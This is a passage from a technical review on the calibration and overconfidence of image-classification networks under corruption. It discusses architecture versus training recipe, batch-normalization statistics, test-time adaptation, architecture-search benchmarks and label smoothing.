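| ResNet | 33 | −0.22 | 0.03 |
| Inception | 13 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| DenseNet | 6 | −0.14 | 0.12 |
| MobileNetV2 | 5 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
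| MobileNetV3 | 10 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

Only MobileNetV3 has sizeable correlations, and with ten networks even 0.60 falls slightly short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. So within these families, a version's relative size or accuracy is of very little use for predicting its calibration on clean images. Some small networks also had slightly better ranking scores (AUROC) for separating correct predictions from errors than the median of 0.85 over all 523 classifiers. The large version of MobileNetV3 scored 0.869 and MobileNetV2 about 0.86.

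These figures don't measure how the four families behave under corruption, which can change their order. In the 2025 survey, ConvNeXt's ECE was more than twice ViT's on clean images, but under corruption it fell while ViT's rose.

### Convolution as an explanation

Minderer and colleagues identified architecture as the explanation by ruling out others, starting with model size. Enlarging a BiT network changes both its accuracy and its ECE, but on clean images no BiT of any size matched the ViTs on both at once.

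After temperature scaling, a 50-layer BiT network pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images had an ECE of 0.0185, 0.0182 or 0.0185 respectively. A wider 101-layer version had ECEs of 0.0272, 0.0311 and 0.0236, with no steady trend. A further experiment varied the number of images and the length of pretraining separately. The number of images had little consistent effect, while longer pretraining made the networks more accurate and slightly worse calibrated.

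Architecture was the remaining explanation. Since neither ViT nor MLP-Mixer uses convolution, the researchers speculated that the spatial assumptions built into a network are important. Convolution builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing anywhere in the image.

The argument has a gap because the survey did not separately test many other parts of training, such as augmentation, regularization and the kind of labels. The survey's results suggest that the kind of pretraining matters. BiT and SimCLR both use ResNets, and the smallest version of each is a 50-layer network with about 25.5 million parameters, but SimCLR tended to be worse calibrated on clean images at a given accuracy.

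The pretraining experiments also covered only BiT and measured ECE only on clean images. They don't show whether more pretraining data helps a network on corrupted images, where ViT and MLP-Mixer had their clearest advantage.

ConvNeXt allows a more direct test of the idea about convolution. It has no attention, but it borrows layer normalization, the GELU activation and much of its training recipe from transformers. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, compared it with BiT, ViT and Swin, using 13 checkpoints that had all had pretraining on ImageNet-21k. They did not use ImageNet-C. Their shifted images were ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, a set of artworks and other renditions (ImageNet-R) and a set of sketches. The table gives the ECE of the smallest network they tested from each family:

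| Network | Parameters | Clean | ImageNet-V2 | Renditions | ImageNet-A | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 86 million | 0.014 | 0.047 | 0.052 | 0.229 | 0.130 |
| Swin-B | 87 million | 0.084 | 0.049 | 0.022 | 0.088 | 0.078 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88 million | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.026 | 0.083 | 0.089 |
| BiT, 50 layers | 25 million | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.155 | 0.429 | 0.249 |

ViT-B/16 was the best calibrated on clean photographs, ConvNeXt-B on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A, and Swin-B on renditions and sketches. No model was consistently best among the larger versions either. BiT did worst on all four shifted sets, much as the 2021 survey would suggest, although ImageNet-A is unfair to BiT, which is a ResNet, because its pictures were selected using a ResNet-50.

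If architecture explains BiT's poor results, convolution alone is unlikely to be the reason, because ConvNeXt is convolutional too. Layer normalization is a more plausible reason, since it limits how much a strange image can change the size of a network's features. But ConvNeXt and the transformers also have similar training recipes, so this comparison can't separate the effect of layer normalization from that of training. The 2025 results on ImageNet-C don't suggest that convolution makes the difference either, because the networks whose ECE rose and those whose ECE fell each include one convolutional network and two transformers.

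BiT's score also depended on how Pinto and colleagues prepared the test images. For every network, they first resized each picture to 256 by 256 pixels and cropped it to the central 224 by 224. They then switched to the settings that the software library recommends for each network. With the same weights, the 50-layer BiT's accuracy on clean photographs rose from 74.0% to 80.1%, and its ECE fell from 0.035 to 0.016. On renditions, its ECE fell from 0.155 to 0.100, still well above that of the other three networks. Part of the apparent difference between architectures can therefore come from resizing and cropping.

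Pinto and colleagues found no consistent winner at detecting misclassified images, but that part of the survey is harder to trust. Their score is positive when wrong predictions tend to have lower confidence than correct ones. On renditions, a large ViT scored −0.34 despite an ECE of only 0.031. The score should be positive if confidence varies between images and nearly matches accuracy at every level, because more confident predictions are then right more often. The new image preparation also lowered the large Swin's score on renditions from 0.37 to −0.25 but barely changed its ECE.

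### Pretraining and the rest of the recipe

Pinto and colleagues also tested versions of Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B without ImageNet-21k pretraining. They used the library's recommended image settings for this comparison, so the figures for the pretrained networks differ slightly from those above.

| Test images | Swin-B, pretrained | Swin-B, not pretrained | ConvNeXt-B, pretrained | ConvNeXt-B, not pretrained |
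|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.085 | 0.051 | 0.029 | 0.033 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.051 | 0.053 | 0.029 | 0.056 |
| Renditions | 0.021 | 0.087 | 0.026 | 0.082 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.086 | 0.204 | 0.083 | 0.226 |
| Sketches | 0.075 | 0.228 | 0.089 | 0.228 |

On sketches, pretraining changed Swin-B's ECE by about 0.15 and ConvNeXt-B's by about 0.14. The two architectures' ECEs differed by 0.014 with pretraining and were the same without it. On clean photographs, pretraining hardly changed ConvNeXt-B's ECE and made Swin-B's worse. The 2021 finding that the amount of pretraining has little consistent effect on clean calibration could therefore be correct even if pretraining has a large effect on unusual images.

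Most of the improvement on sketches seems to have come from higher accuracy rather than lower confidence. If the networks were overconfident on sketches at every level of confidence, their mean confidence equals their accuracy plus ECE. For Swin-B, that gives a mean confidence of about 53% with pretraining, against an accuracy of 45%, and about 55% without pretraining, against an accuracy of 33%.

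The pretrained Swin-B may be another case of the offset. With the test sets ordered by its accuracy, from 84.8% on clean photographs to 45.4% on sketches, its ECE falls from 0.085 to 0.021 and then rises to 0.086 and 0.075. This is roughly the pattern expected if the network began underconfident and ended overconfident, but Pinto and colleagues do not report the direction of the error, so this is only a guess. In the 2025 survey, the Swin checkpoint, which had no extra pretraining, grew steadily more overconfident under corruption, so any claim about how Swin behaves would depend on the checkpoint.

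These results are limited evidence about noise and blur. The shifted pictures were natural images and artworks, and public checkpoints with and without pretraining can differ in other parts of the training recipe.

The 523 classifiers provide further evidence about training, though only on clean images. The best of them, both in calibration and in separating right from wrong predictions, were ViTs. However, many other ViTs did not come close. Galil and colleagues compared seven ways of training a ViT, three of which produced outstanding networks and four of which did not, and looked for what the successful ones had in common:

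- Extra pretraining was not necessary, since one of the three successful recipes had none and one of the four others included it.
- The optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights, did not explain the result, because the same one appeared on both sides.
- Strong augmentation was an unlikely cause, because two of the successful recipes did without it.

The only remaining difference was that the successful recipes processed 4,096 images at a time and the others 2,048 or fewer. Galil and colleagues doubted that this was enough to explain such large gaps. Something in the training evidently matters a great deal for a ViT's confidence, but they could not identify it. This also weakens the 2021 comparison between families, because the ViTs in that survey came from the paper that introduced the architecture, and that paper's recipe is one of the three successful ones. ViTs trained in other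 ways might have ranked lower. But no other architecture matched the best ViTs under any recipe in the collection, so architecture may still matter when combined with the right training.

Knowledge distillation had the clearest effect in that survey. It trains one network, the student, to reproduce the probabilities of another, the teacher. Galil and colleagues compared pairs of networks that had the same architecture and the same training except for distillation. Distillation improved both ECE and the ranking score more than adversarial training, extra pretraining or training on loosely labelled images did. It often helped even when the teacher was worse than the student on both measures. They leave the reason open. One possible reason is that a teacher's probabilities are less extreme than ordinary labels, which give one class a probability of 1 and the others 0, but this would not easily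 explain why distillation also helped to rank right predictions above wrong ones.

Matched pairs like these are much better evidence of a cause than a comparison between families. But they are rare among public checkpoints, and these pairs were not tested on corrupted images.

### Different checkpoints under one name

Networks outside such pairs differ in nearly every respect. ConvNeXt-B and ResNet-50 in the 2025 survey differ in their layers, normalization, activation function, number of parameters, pretraining data and training recipe, as well as in accuracy. Hekler and colleagues acknowledge that any of several such differences could have caused the newer networks' underconfidence, and that separating them would take large-scale training experiments. They lean towards training as the reason ECE fell as severity increased, because ECE rose with severity, as it usually does, when they retrained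 some of the same architectures on medical images.

Adding more checkpoints to a survey does not necessarily separate the effects of architecture and training. New architectures tend to be released with new training recipes, and few people retrain old networks with them. A survey of hundreds of networks can therefore contain far fewer independent combinations of architecture and training than its size suggests.

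Pinto and colleagues and Hekler and colleagues both tested a ConvNeXt-B from the same software library, pretrained on the full ImageNet collection, but they reported different calibration errors. Pinto and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 85.5% and an ECE of 0.029, while Hekler and colleagues measured 86.2% and 0.094. The choice of bins probably doesn't explain the gap in ECE, because Pinto and colleagues got almost the same result with bins that adapt to the data. Their result also didn't change when they switched to the other way of preparing the images. The most likely explanation is that the two surveys used different weights. The gap of 0.065 is larger than the difference in ECE between ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/16 on clean images in either survey.

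## Experiments that change one part of the architecture

Researchers can find causes more directly by training one network several times and changing a single part each time than by comparing downloaded checkpoints. In 2017, Guo and colleagues varied depth, width, batch normalization and weight decay in this way.

### Depth, width, normalization and weight decay

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* tested the effects of depth and width by training ResNets on CIFAR-100. One set of networks had 64 filters in every layer and differed in the number of layers. The other had 14 layers and differed in the number of filters per layer. Expected calibration error (ECE) grew substantially with both depth and width, although larger networks can make fewer errors. The smallest networks were also somewhat miscalibrated.

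One experiment compared a 6-layer convolutional network trained with batch normalization to the same network trained without it. The network with batch normalization was slightly more accurate but worse calibrated, whether the learning rate was high or low.

Weight decay keeps a network's weights small by penalizing their squared size in the training loss. It is part of the training recipe rather than the architecture, but it helps explain the other results. When Guo and colleagues increased weight decay in a 110-layer ResNet, ECE kept falling well past the amount that gave the best accuracy. Choosing weight decay by accuracy alone may therefore make a network more overconfident than necessary.

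All these tests used clean images, so they don't show how confident a deep ResNet stays on noisy images. Guo and colleagues also said they could not claim causality, and the trend with size did not hold across later model families.

### Why training keeps enlarging the logits

Their explanation starts from the training loss, which for one image is −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. A network that already classifies nearly every training image correctly can still lower the loss by making its logits larger.

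In the earlier example, the three classes have logits (4, 1, 0). If the first class is correct, the loss is 0.066, and doubling the logits cuts it to 0.003 without changing the prediction. If the second class is correct, doubling them raises the loss from 3.07 to 6.00. The network classifies almost all training images correctly, so larger logits reduce the training loss. But if the second class is correct for 28% of new images and the first for the rest, doubling the logits raises the average loss on new images from 0.91 to 1.68. Guo and colleagues suggest that a bigger network becomes more confident on average because it can reduce its training loss further.

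Weight decay counteracts this by penalizing large weights. In a network with batch normalization, it probably restrains the logits mostly through the last layer, because doubling the weights just before a normalization step barely changes the step's output during training.

Guo and colleagues followed a 110-layer ResNet through training on CIFAR-100. After 250 passes through the data, they cut the learning rate to a tenth, and both the error rate and the loss on test images dropped immediately. The test loss then rose because the network's probabilities were getting worse, even as the test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. The temperature needed to correct those probabilities rose throughout training.

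If oversized logits are the main problem, dividing them all by the same number should remove much of the overconfidence. The table shows results on CIFAR-100. Stochastic depth randomly skips blocks of layers during training.

| Network | Test error | ECE | Test loss | Test loss after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 110 layers | 27.8% | 0.165 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| ResNet, 110 layers, stochastic depth | 24.9% | 0.127 | 1.12 | 0.86 |
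| Wide ResNet, 32 layers | 28.0% | 0.150 | 1.34 | 1.06 |
| DenseNet, 40 layers | 26.5% | 0.104 | 1.01 | 0.90 |
| LeNet, 5 layers | 44.9% | 0.049 | 1.66 | 1.66 |

Temperature scaling reduced test loss by 30% for the plain ResNet, 11% for the DenseNet and less than 1% for LeNet, which fits the explanation well.

The DenseNet's lower ECE may be due to its depth or training rather than its dense connections. The DenseNet had 40 layers instead of 110, and Guo and colleagues trained each design with the recipe from its original paper. The two 110-layer ResNets differ by 0.039 in ECE, nearly two-thirds of the difference between the plain ResNet and the DenseNet, so training could account for a good part of the DenseNet's advantage.

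### When stored statistics no longer fit

Batch normalization may cause a separate problem on corrupted images. For a value x in one channel, it calculates

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

where μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. After training, μ and σ² normally stay at stored values from clean photographs.

The invented values below show what can go wrong in one channel. The example assumes that the channel's values follow a bell curve and leaves out the learned rescaling after normalization.

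| Images | Before normalization | After, with stored statistics | Average after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | mean 2, standard deviation 1 | mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 0.40 |
| Noisy | mean 5, standard deviation 2 | mean 3, standard deviation 2 | 3.06 |
| Blurred | mean 1, standard deviation 0.5 | mean −1, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.004 |

Noise makes this channel nearly eight times as active as it was on clean photographs, and blur reduces its activity almost to zero. The next layer never received such inputs in training. If the network instead calculated μ and σ² from a batch of the corrupted images, the channel's average after ReLU would be 0.40 in all three rows.

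*Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (Nado, Padhy and colleagues, 2020) tested this change without retraining any weights. The experiments used a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10-C with batches of 500 images and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C with batches of 100. With stored statistics, corruption pushed the ResNet-20's activations outside the range they had covered in training. Accuracy and Brier score worsened as the features near the end of the network moved further from their usual values. Using statistics from the test batch brought most of the activations back into range. A concurrent study, *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020), examined the same idea.

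### Effects on accuracy

Nado and colleagues measured a mean corruption error of 60.28 on ImageNet-C for a ResNet-50 that used statistics from the test batch. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured 76.7 for their ResNet-50, though the two networks came from different training runs.

A more recent test shows the effect at each severity for a single set of weights. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, ran a 28-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10-C in batches of 200:

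| Severity | Accuracy, stored statistics | Accuracy, test-batch statistics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9% | 90.4% |
| 2 | 81.3% | 88.3% |
| 3 | 74.9% | 86.5% |
| 4 | 67.6% | 83.4% |
| 5 | 56.5% | 79.6% |

At severity 5, changing only the statistics recovered 23 points of accuracy, so the learned filters were still extracting a lot of useful information from badly corrupted images. The average gain over all severities was 26 points for noise, 14 for blur, 7 for digital corruptions and 5 for weather. The new statistics lowered accuracy in a few of the 75 test sets, all with mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, where the network with stored statistics was already at least 90% accurate. The stored statistics probably still fitted those images, so replacing them with estimates from 200 images only added error.

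Guha Majumdar and Saha did not measure calibration. If mean confidence at severity 5 had stayed the same, the gain in accuracy would have lowered the confidence gap by 23 points. But more familiar activations could also have raised confidence.

### Effects on calibration

In Nado and colleagues' tests, using test-batch statistics improved both calibration and accuracy on corrupted images. On ImageNet-C, it made the ResNet-50 slightly less confident and more accurate at a given level of confidence, without making it underconfident. With stored statistics, the ResNet-20 produced many logits of unusually large magnitude on corrupted images, which is consistent with its higher confidence.

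Normalization brings activations back to their usual range, but it adjusts each channel separately and doesn't restore the relationships between channels. Nado and colleagues found that these relationships still differed from those on training images, and suggest that this may be why confidence stayed below its level on clean images. The denominator in the formula also acts somewhat like a temperature that adapts to each batch. If noise increases a channel's variance, dividing by the new σ shrinks its output. Ordinary temperature scaling, fitted on clean images and used with stored statistics, improved calibration less than normalizing with each batch's own statistics.

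The effects on calibration and accuracy are easier to tell apart in results on uncorrupted but difficult photographs. Here, an ensemble averages the probabilities of ten networks.

| Network and images | Accuracy, stored | Accuracy, test batch | ECE, stored | ECE, test batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-V2 | 62.0% | 58.3% | 0.085 | 0.065 |
| Ensemble of ResNet-50s, ImageNet-V2 | 65.5% | 62.1% | 0.020 | 0.026 |
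| DenseNet-121, ImageNet-A | 1.8% | 1.9% | 0.407 | 0.290 |

The DenseNet's accuracy hardly changed, but its ECE fell by 0.117. If it was overconfident at every level of confidence, its mean confidence fell from about 43% to 31%. The single ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-V2 fell by nearly 4 points and, by the same calculation, its mean confidence fell by nearly 6. Its ECE therefore improved even though it made more mistakes. Its Brier score got slightly worse, so its probabilities were not better overall.

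On ImageNet-C, the new statistics gave the ensemble its best accuracy and Brier score but a worse ECE. Nado and colleagues attribute the worse ECE to the number of bins. Another possibility is that averaging ten networks had already lowered confidence enough, and the new statistics lowered it too far.

The method also failed on EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, which was trained on 300 million extra images. Its accuracy and calibration on ImageNet-C both got worse. Nado and colleagues suspect that many of the extra images resembled the corrupted ones, which would make the stored statistics more useful than those from a small test batch. The same change could therefore have opposite effects on a ResNet-50 and a heavily pretrained network.

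The kind of corruption in a test batch matters more than which batch it is. Statistics from the first batch of a corrupted test set worked almost as well on all the later batches. Even when a batch mixed 19 corruption types, its own statistics worked better than the stored ones.

### Is batch normalization to blame?

Nado and colleagues tested a ResNet-20 with no normalization, which they made trainable with a special initialization method called Fixup. It did well on clean images but deteriorated under corruption much as the network with stored statistics did. The trouble therefore seems to come from corruption changing the activations, which happens with or without batch normalization. Batch normalization can correct part of this change only if it uses fresh statistics instead of stored ones.

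They also tested where in the network the correction is needed. Updating the statistics in only the last normalization layer gave worse results than updating none, apparently because the earlier layers had already distorted the features too much. But when they trained a ResNet-20 with a single normalization layer, placed just before the final layer, updating that layer's statistics gave most of the improvement in calibration. The normalization steps inside an ordinary ResNet may therefore matter partly because the surrounding weights were trained with them in place.

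Instance normalization calculates the mean and variance separately for each image, so it needs no stored statistics. It considerably improved calibration on CIFAR-10-C but lowered accuracy. Brightness and contrast may carry some information about the class, which this normalization would remove.

Claims about how test-time adaptation affects calibration need to distinguish updating the normalization statistics from training further on the test images. TENT does both. It adjusts the learned scales and shifts in the normalization layers to reduce per-image entropy, which directly rewards confident predictions. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports that calibration error on CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise tripled during this training. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's tests, TENT's average accuracy was only about 1 point higher than that of new statistics alone. *Uncertainty-Calibrated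 Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024) found severe overconfidence in other adaptation methods too, with ECEs of 0.356 and 0.276 for two of them on a vision transformer.

### Thousands of small networks with one recipe

Architecture search automates the search for good network designs. Researchers have trained every design in some limited collections and published the results so that search methods can be compared with little computation. The networks in such a collection share one training recipe, so differences between them are easier to attribute to architecture.

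*NATS-Bench* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2020) provides two collections of networks. In the first, every network repeats a small block called a cell, which has four points joined by six connections. Each connection can be a 1×1 convolution, a 3×3 convolution, average pooling, a skip connection or nothing. This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, of which 6,466 are distinct. The second collection keeps one cell and varies the number of channels at five places, with eight choices at each, giving 8⁵ = 32,768 networks. The datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of 16-by-16-pixel ImageNet pictures in 120 classes.

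In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) tested the 6,466 networks with different cells. Training altered the images only with random flips and crops, so none of the networks had been trained on anything like the test corruptions. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C varied widely between designs, and a high rank on one type of corruption usually did not reliably predict a high rank on another. Networks with more convolution weights tended to do better.

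How the operations were connected also mattered. Jung and colleagues compared 408 networks whose cells all had exactly two 3×3 convolutions and no 1×1 convolutions. The 20 most accurate on corrupted images mostly applied one convolution after the other. They almost never had a convolution directly between the cell's input and output, but a skip connection there did not seem to hurt. The most accurate network on clean images differed from the most accurate on corrupted images in two of its six connections. Changing any one connection in the network that was best on clean images lowered its accuracy on both clean and corrupted images.

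These are accuracy results, but the researchers also calculated each network's mean confidence, separately for correct and incorrect predictions, on clean images, corrupted images and images altered by a gradient attack. Their paper plots confidence only for the clean and attacked images.

### Confidence as an attack gets stronger

The gradient attack, known as the fast gradient sign method, changes every pixel in a single step:

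attacked image = image + ε × sign(gradient)

The sign of the gradient, +1 or −1, shows whether making a pixel brighter or darker would raise the network's loss. Every pixel therefore changes by the same amount, ε, in the direction that raises the loss. Jung and colleagues used values of ε from 0.1 to 8, and also 255, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

As the damage strength ε increased, confidence in correct predictions fell, while confidence in wrong predictions rose and then fell. So even with one kind of damage and one training recipe, stronger damage can make errors more or less confident, depending on where in the range of ε the test starts.

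The rise probably happens because a small step adds evidence for a wrong class. The attack calculates its direction only once, from the clean image, so a large step can go past the point where that direction still adds such evidence. The change is then less related to any class and more like patterned noise. Under the earlier theory, the features would first become more aligned with a wrong class and then less aligned.

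Average confidence in errors may also rise partly because a stronger attack changes which images the network misclassifies. With a very weak attack, most errors are on difficult images, which the network already classified with low confidence. A stronger attack adds errors on easy images, where confidence may be higher, so the average can rise even if confidence doesn't rise on any particular image.

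Ordinary noise doesn't follow the gradient, so confidence in errors need not rise in the same way under Gaussian noise. The recorded data could answer this for all 75 versions of CIFAR-10-C. A network's confidence gap on each version is

accuracy × confidence when right + (1 − accuracy) × confidence when wrong − accuracy

For example, a network that is 50% accurate, with a confidence of 0.9 when right and 0.7 when wrong, has an average confidence of 0.45 + 0.35 = 0.80. The gap between its confidence and its accuracy is therefore 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. Comparing this gap between cells with and without a given connection, when both have lost the same amount of accuracy, would test fairly directly how architecture affects overconfidence under corruption.

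### Calibration across a search space

*A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) measured ECE for 117,702 trained networks, covering all 39,234 designs in the two NATS-Bench collections on three datasets. The results on clean images only partly support the 2017 findings.

When Tao and colleagues widened a network from 8 to 64 channels, its ECE on small ImageNet pictures rose from about 0.03 to 0.08, which is consistent with Guo and colleagues' experiment. On CIFAR-10, width had only a modest effect. Across the full range of sizes, calibration on CIFAR-10 first got worse as networks grew and then improved. Tao and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have missed this pattern because they ignored small networks that performed badly. Cells with more convolution weights were not worse calibrated, although their ECEs varied less.

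The ranking of designs by ECE also depended on the data. Designs that ranked well on CIFAR-10 did not consistently rank well on CIFAR-100, although both datasets contain the same kind of small pictures. Among the 1,000 most accurate designs, the rankings on CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet pictures were negatively correlated. These disagreements suggest that good calibration is not a stable property of an architecture.

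Temperature scaling changed the networks' ranking again. On CIFAR-10, a network's ECE before scaling had almost no correlation with its ECE afterwards. Many of the original differences in ECE may therefore have come from differences in the overall size of the logits, which scaling removes. The ranking after scaling also depended heavily on the number of bins used to compute ECE.

The evidence on corruption is indirect. Tao and colleagues compared ECE on clean images with accuracy on several corruptions and with the area under a curve (AUC) for CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise. Among the 1,000 most accurate designs, those with higher accuracy and AUC on corrupted images tended to have lower ECE on clean ones. This relation mostly disappeared when less accurate designs were included. They did not report ECE on corrupted images, so the benchmark doesn't show which designs become overconfident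 on them.

They also looked for designs that were both accurate and well calibrated, using this score:

score = 2 × accuracy × (1 − ECE) / [accuracy + (1 − ECE)]

All 20 of the top designs on CIFAR-10 had a skip connection from the cell's input to its output. This suggests that skip connections may improve calibration but doesn't establish it, because the score used to rank the designs combines accuracy and ECE. For a network with an accuracy of 0.94 and an ECE of 0.04, which scores 0.950, raising accuracy by 0.01 or lowering ECE by 0.01 improves the score by almost the same amount. All of the top 20 could therefore have skip connections just because they improve accuracy. A better test would compare networks with and without that connection at similar accuracy.

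### Tested and untested causes in the four families

All four families normally use batch normalization, so stale statistics could affect any of them and could help explain why they all struggle with corruption. Stale statistics would explain the differences between families only if corruption shifted the activations more in some families than in others, and the experiments above do not make that comparison.

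For ResNet, these experiments varied depth, width and weight decay on clean images, and the source of the normalization statistics on corrupted images. The evidence on skip connections is weaker because those studies measured accuracy under corruption and, on clean images, a score that combines accuracy with expected calibration error (ECE). None of them removed the skip connections from a ResNet and measured its confidence gap under noise, so the idea that skip connections help noise reach the last layer at full strength is still a hypothesis.

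Studies have compared DenseNet with other whole networks, but none has isolated the effect of its dense connections. In Guo and colleagues' tests, DenseNet was better calibrated than 110-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but slightly worse than a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet. Tao and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121, a Wide ResNet and four ResNets for 200 passes each, using three loss functions. The networks' ECEs on CIFAR-10 barely correlated with those on CIFAR-100, so it is hard to attribute any fixed level of confidence to the connections. Both studies made these comparisons on clean images. The DenseNet-121 result with test-batch statistics shows that a DenseNet's confidence can change greatly even when its learned weights stay the same, but that result came from difficult photographs rather than corrupted ones.

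The closest evidence on Inception comes from cells in the search collections that have parallel paths with 1×1 and 3×3 convolutions. But neither study isolates the effect of those paths, and the cells contain no 5×5 filters, so the results give little evidence about whether larger filters average out noise and lower confidence.

These experiments do not include MobileNet's distinctive parts. The five operations in the search collections include no depthwise convolutions, and none of the studies above varied an activation cap, such as the one in ReLU6, in an ordinarily trained network. Tests of activation functions and pooling in adversarially trained networks are a different kind of evidence because the training recipe changes too. To test the cap directly, one could train two copies of MobileNetV2 with the same recipe, one with ReLU6 and one with plain ReLU, and compare their confidence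 gaps on ImageNet-C when their accuracy has dropped by the same amount.

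## Experiments that change the training recipe

Researchers can also keep the architecture fixed and change how they train it. Guo and colleagues traced overconfidence to a training loss that keeps falling as the logits grow. Label smoothing changes the targets in that loss so that very large logits raise it instead.

### Label smoothing

*Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), the paper behind Inception-v3, introduced label smoothing. The method takes a small share ε of the probability away from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all K classes. *Deep Visual Re-Identification with Confidence* (2019) writes the new targets as

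correct class: 1 − ε(K − 1)/K

each other class: ε/K

With ε = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the target is 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for each other class. The Inception paper also describes these targets as the average labels that would result from replacing one label in ten with a class drawn at random.

The loss is lowest when the softmax probabilities equal the targets, which happens when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by ln(0.9001/0.0001), or about 9.1. The table shows the loss on one image for different sizes of this gap, assuming that the other 999 logits are equal.

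| Lead of the correct logit | Confidence | Loss, ordinary target | Loss, smoothed target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.13 | 2.05 | 2.54 |
| 9.1 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.01 |
| 15 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 1.50 |
| 20 | 0.999998 | 0.000002 | 2.00 |

A larger lead always lowers the loss with an ordinary target, though by less and less. With a smoothed target, the loss starts to rise once the lead passes 9.1, so training stops pushing the logits apart when confidence reaches about 90%. Smoothing has a much smaller effect on accuracy. *Deep Visual Re-Identification with Confidence* reports that the original improvement on ImageNet was around 0.2% in top-1 error.

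Label smoothing treats every training image alike, so it doesn't teach a network to be less confident on noisy or blurred images than on clean ones. When the classes are balanced, it also leaves the optimal constant solution unchanged, because that solution already gives every class the same probability. Any effect on corrupted images must come from the smaller lead that the network learned to give the top class on clean images.

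An invented example shows how large that effect can be. Two networks both classify 90% of clean images correctly. The first has a lead of 15, and the second, trained with smoothing, has a lead of 9.1. A corruption halves both leads and lowers both accuracies to 40%. The first network's confidence is now 0.64, which is 24 points too high, and the second's is 0.09, which is 31 points too low. But temperature scaling on the clean images would divide the first network's logits by about 1.65, and the two networks would then have the same confidence on every image, clean or corrupted.

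### Smoothing tested on ImageNet-C

In 2021, Minderer and colleagues trained copies of EfficientNet-B4 on ImageNet with different amounts of label smoothing, then measured their ECE on ImageNet-C. Without any correction, the best-calibrated copies were trained with smoothing, and the best amount of smoothing depended on the severity of the corruption.

Minderer and colleagues then corrected each copy with a temperature fitted on clean images. After this correction, the copy trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity. The optimal temperatures also showed that more smoothing simply made the networks less confident overall. They conclude that smoothing acts like a temperature not fitted to data. They recommend training without smoothing and applying temperature scaling afterwards, and report that ResNets behave similarly.

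If a network trained with smoothing has suitable confidence on corrupted images, it may therefore just have started out underconfident, like EfficientNet-NoisyStudent.

Inception-v3's very low confidence on pure noise could come partly from smoothed targets rather than from its parallel filters. PyTorch's *torchvision.models.inception v3* page describes the library's weights as "ported from the original paper", which makes smoothing likely, although the page does not list the training settings. Thomas, a contributor to PyTorch's forum, says the library's model follows the TensorFlow implementation rather than the paper. Training Inception-v3 with and without smoothing would show how much of its low confidence comes from the targets. Smoothing would not explain the whole Inception family's behavior, since GoogLeNet is older than the technique.

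### Recipes behind public checkpoints

Many public checkpoints were also trained on targets produced by mixup or CutMix. Mixup blends two training images and divides the target between their classes in the same proportions. An image that is 70% dog and 30% cat has a target of 0.7 for "dog" and 0.3 for "cat". CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and divides the target according to the area each image covers.

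The published recipes for the families in question differ a good deal:

| Weights | Passes through the data | Softened or mixed targets |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, older PyTorch weights | 90 | none listed |
| ResNet-50, newer PyTorch weights | 600 | smoothing of 0.1, mixup and CutMix |
| ResNet-50, NVIDIA, shorter versions | 50 or 90 | smoothing of 0.1 |
| ResNet-50, NVIDIA, longest version | 250 | smoothing of 0.1 and mixup |
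| ResNet-50, *ResNet strikes back* | 100, 300 or 600 | mixup and CutMix, with a full target for each class |
| Inception-v3, PyTorch weights | not listed | probably smoothing |
| DenseNet and MobileNet, PyTorch weights | not established | not established |

The two PyTorch recipes come from *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision’s Latest Primitives* (2021), which also used the newer one for ResNet-101, ResNet-152 and a ResNeXt. It gives no recipe for DenseNet or MobileNet, so anyone comparing those weights with a ResNet's would first need to find out how they were trained. NVIDIA publishes separate settings for its ResNet-50. Even its 50-pass version used label smoothing, so a short training run doesn't guarantee that a model was trained without it.

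*ResNet strikes back* handles mixed images differently. Its loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and sets the target to 1 for every class in the mix, so the image that is 70% dog and 30% cat counts as fully dog and fully cat. Researchers usually measure the trained network's confidence with a softmax, which forces the class probabilities to sum to 1, so the confidence they measure is not the quantity that the training loss adjusted.

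The two sets of PyTorch weights for ResNet-50 are the most useful pair because they share one architecture, with 25,557,032 parameters. The newer set is the default, according to PyTorch's *resnet50* page. In its training recipe, no class has a target above 0.9001, and mixing two images often lowers the largest target further. With PyTorch's settings, the larger share averages about 0.90 under mixup and 0.75 under CutMix, before rectangles that extend past the image edge are trimmed.

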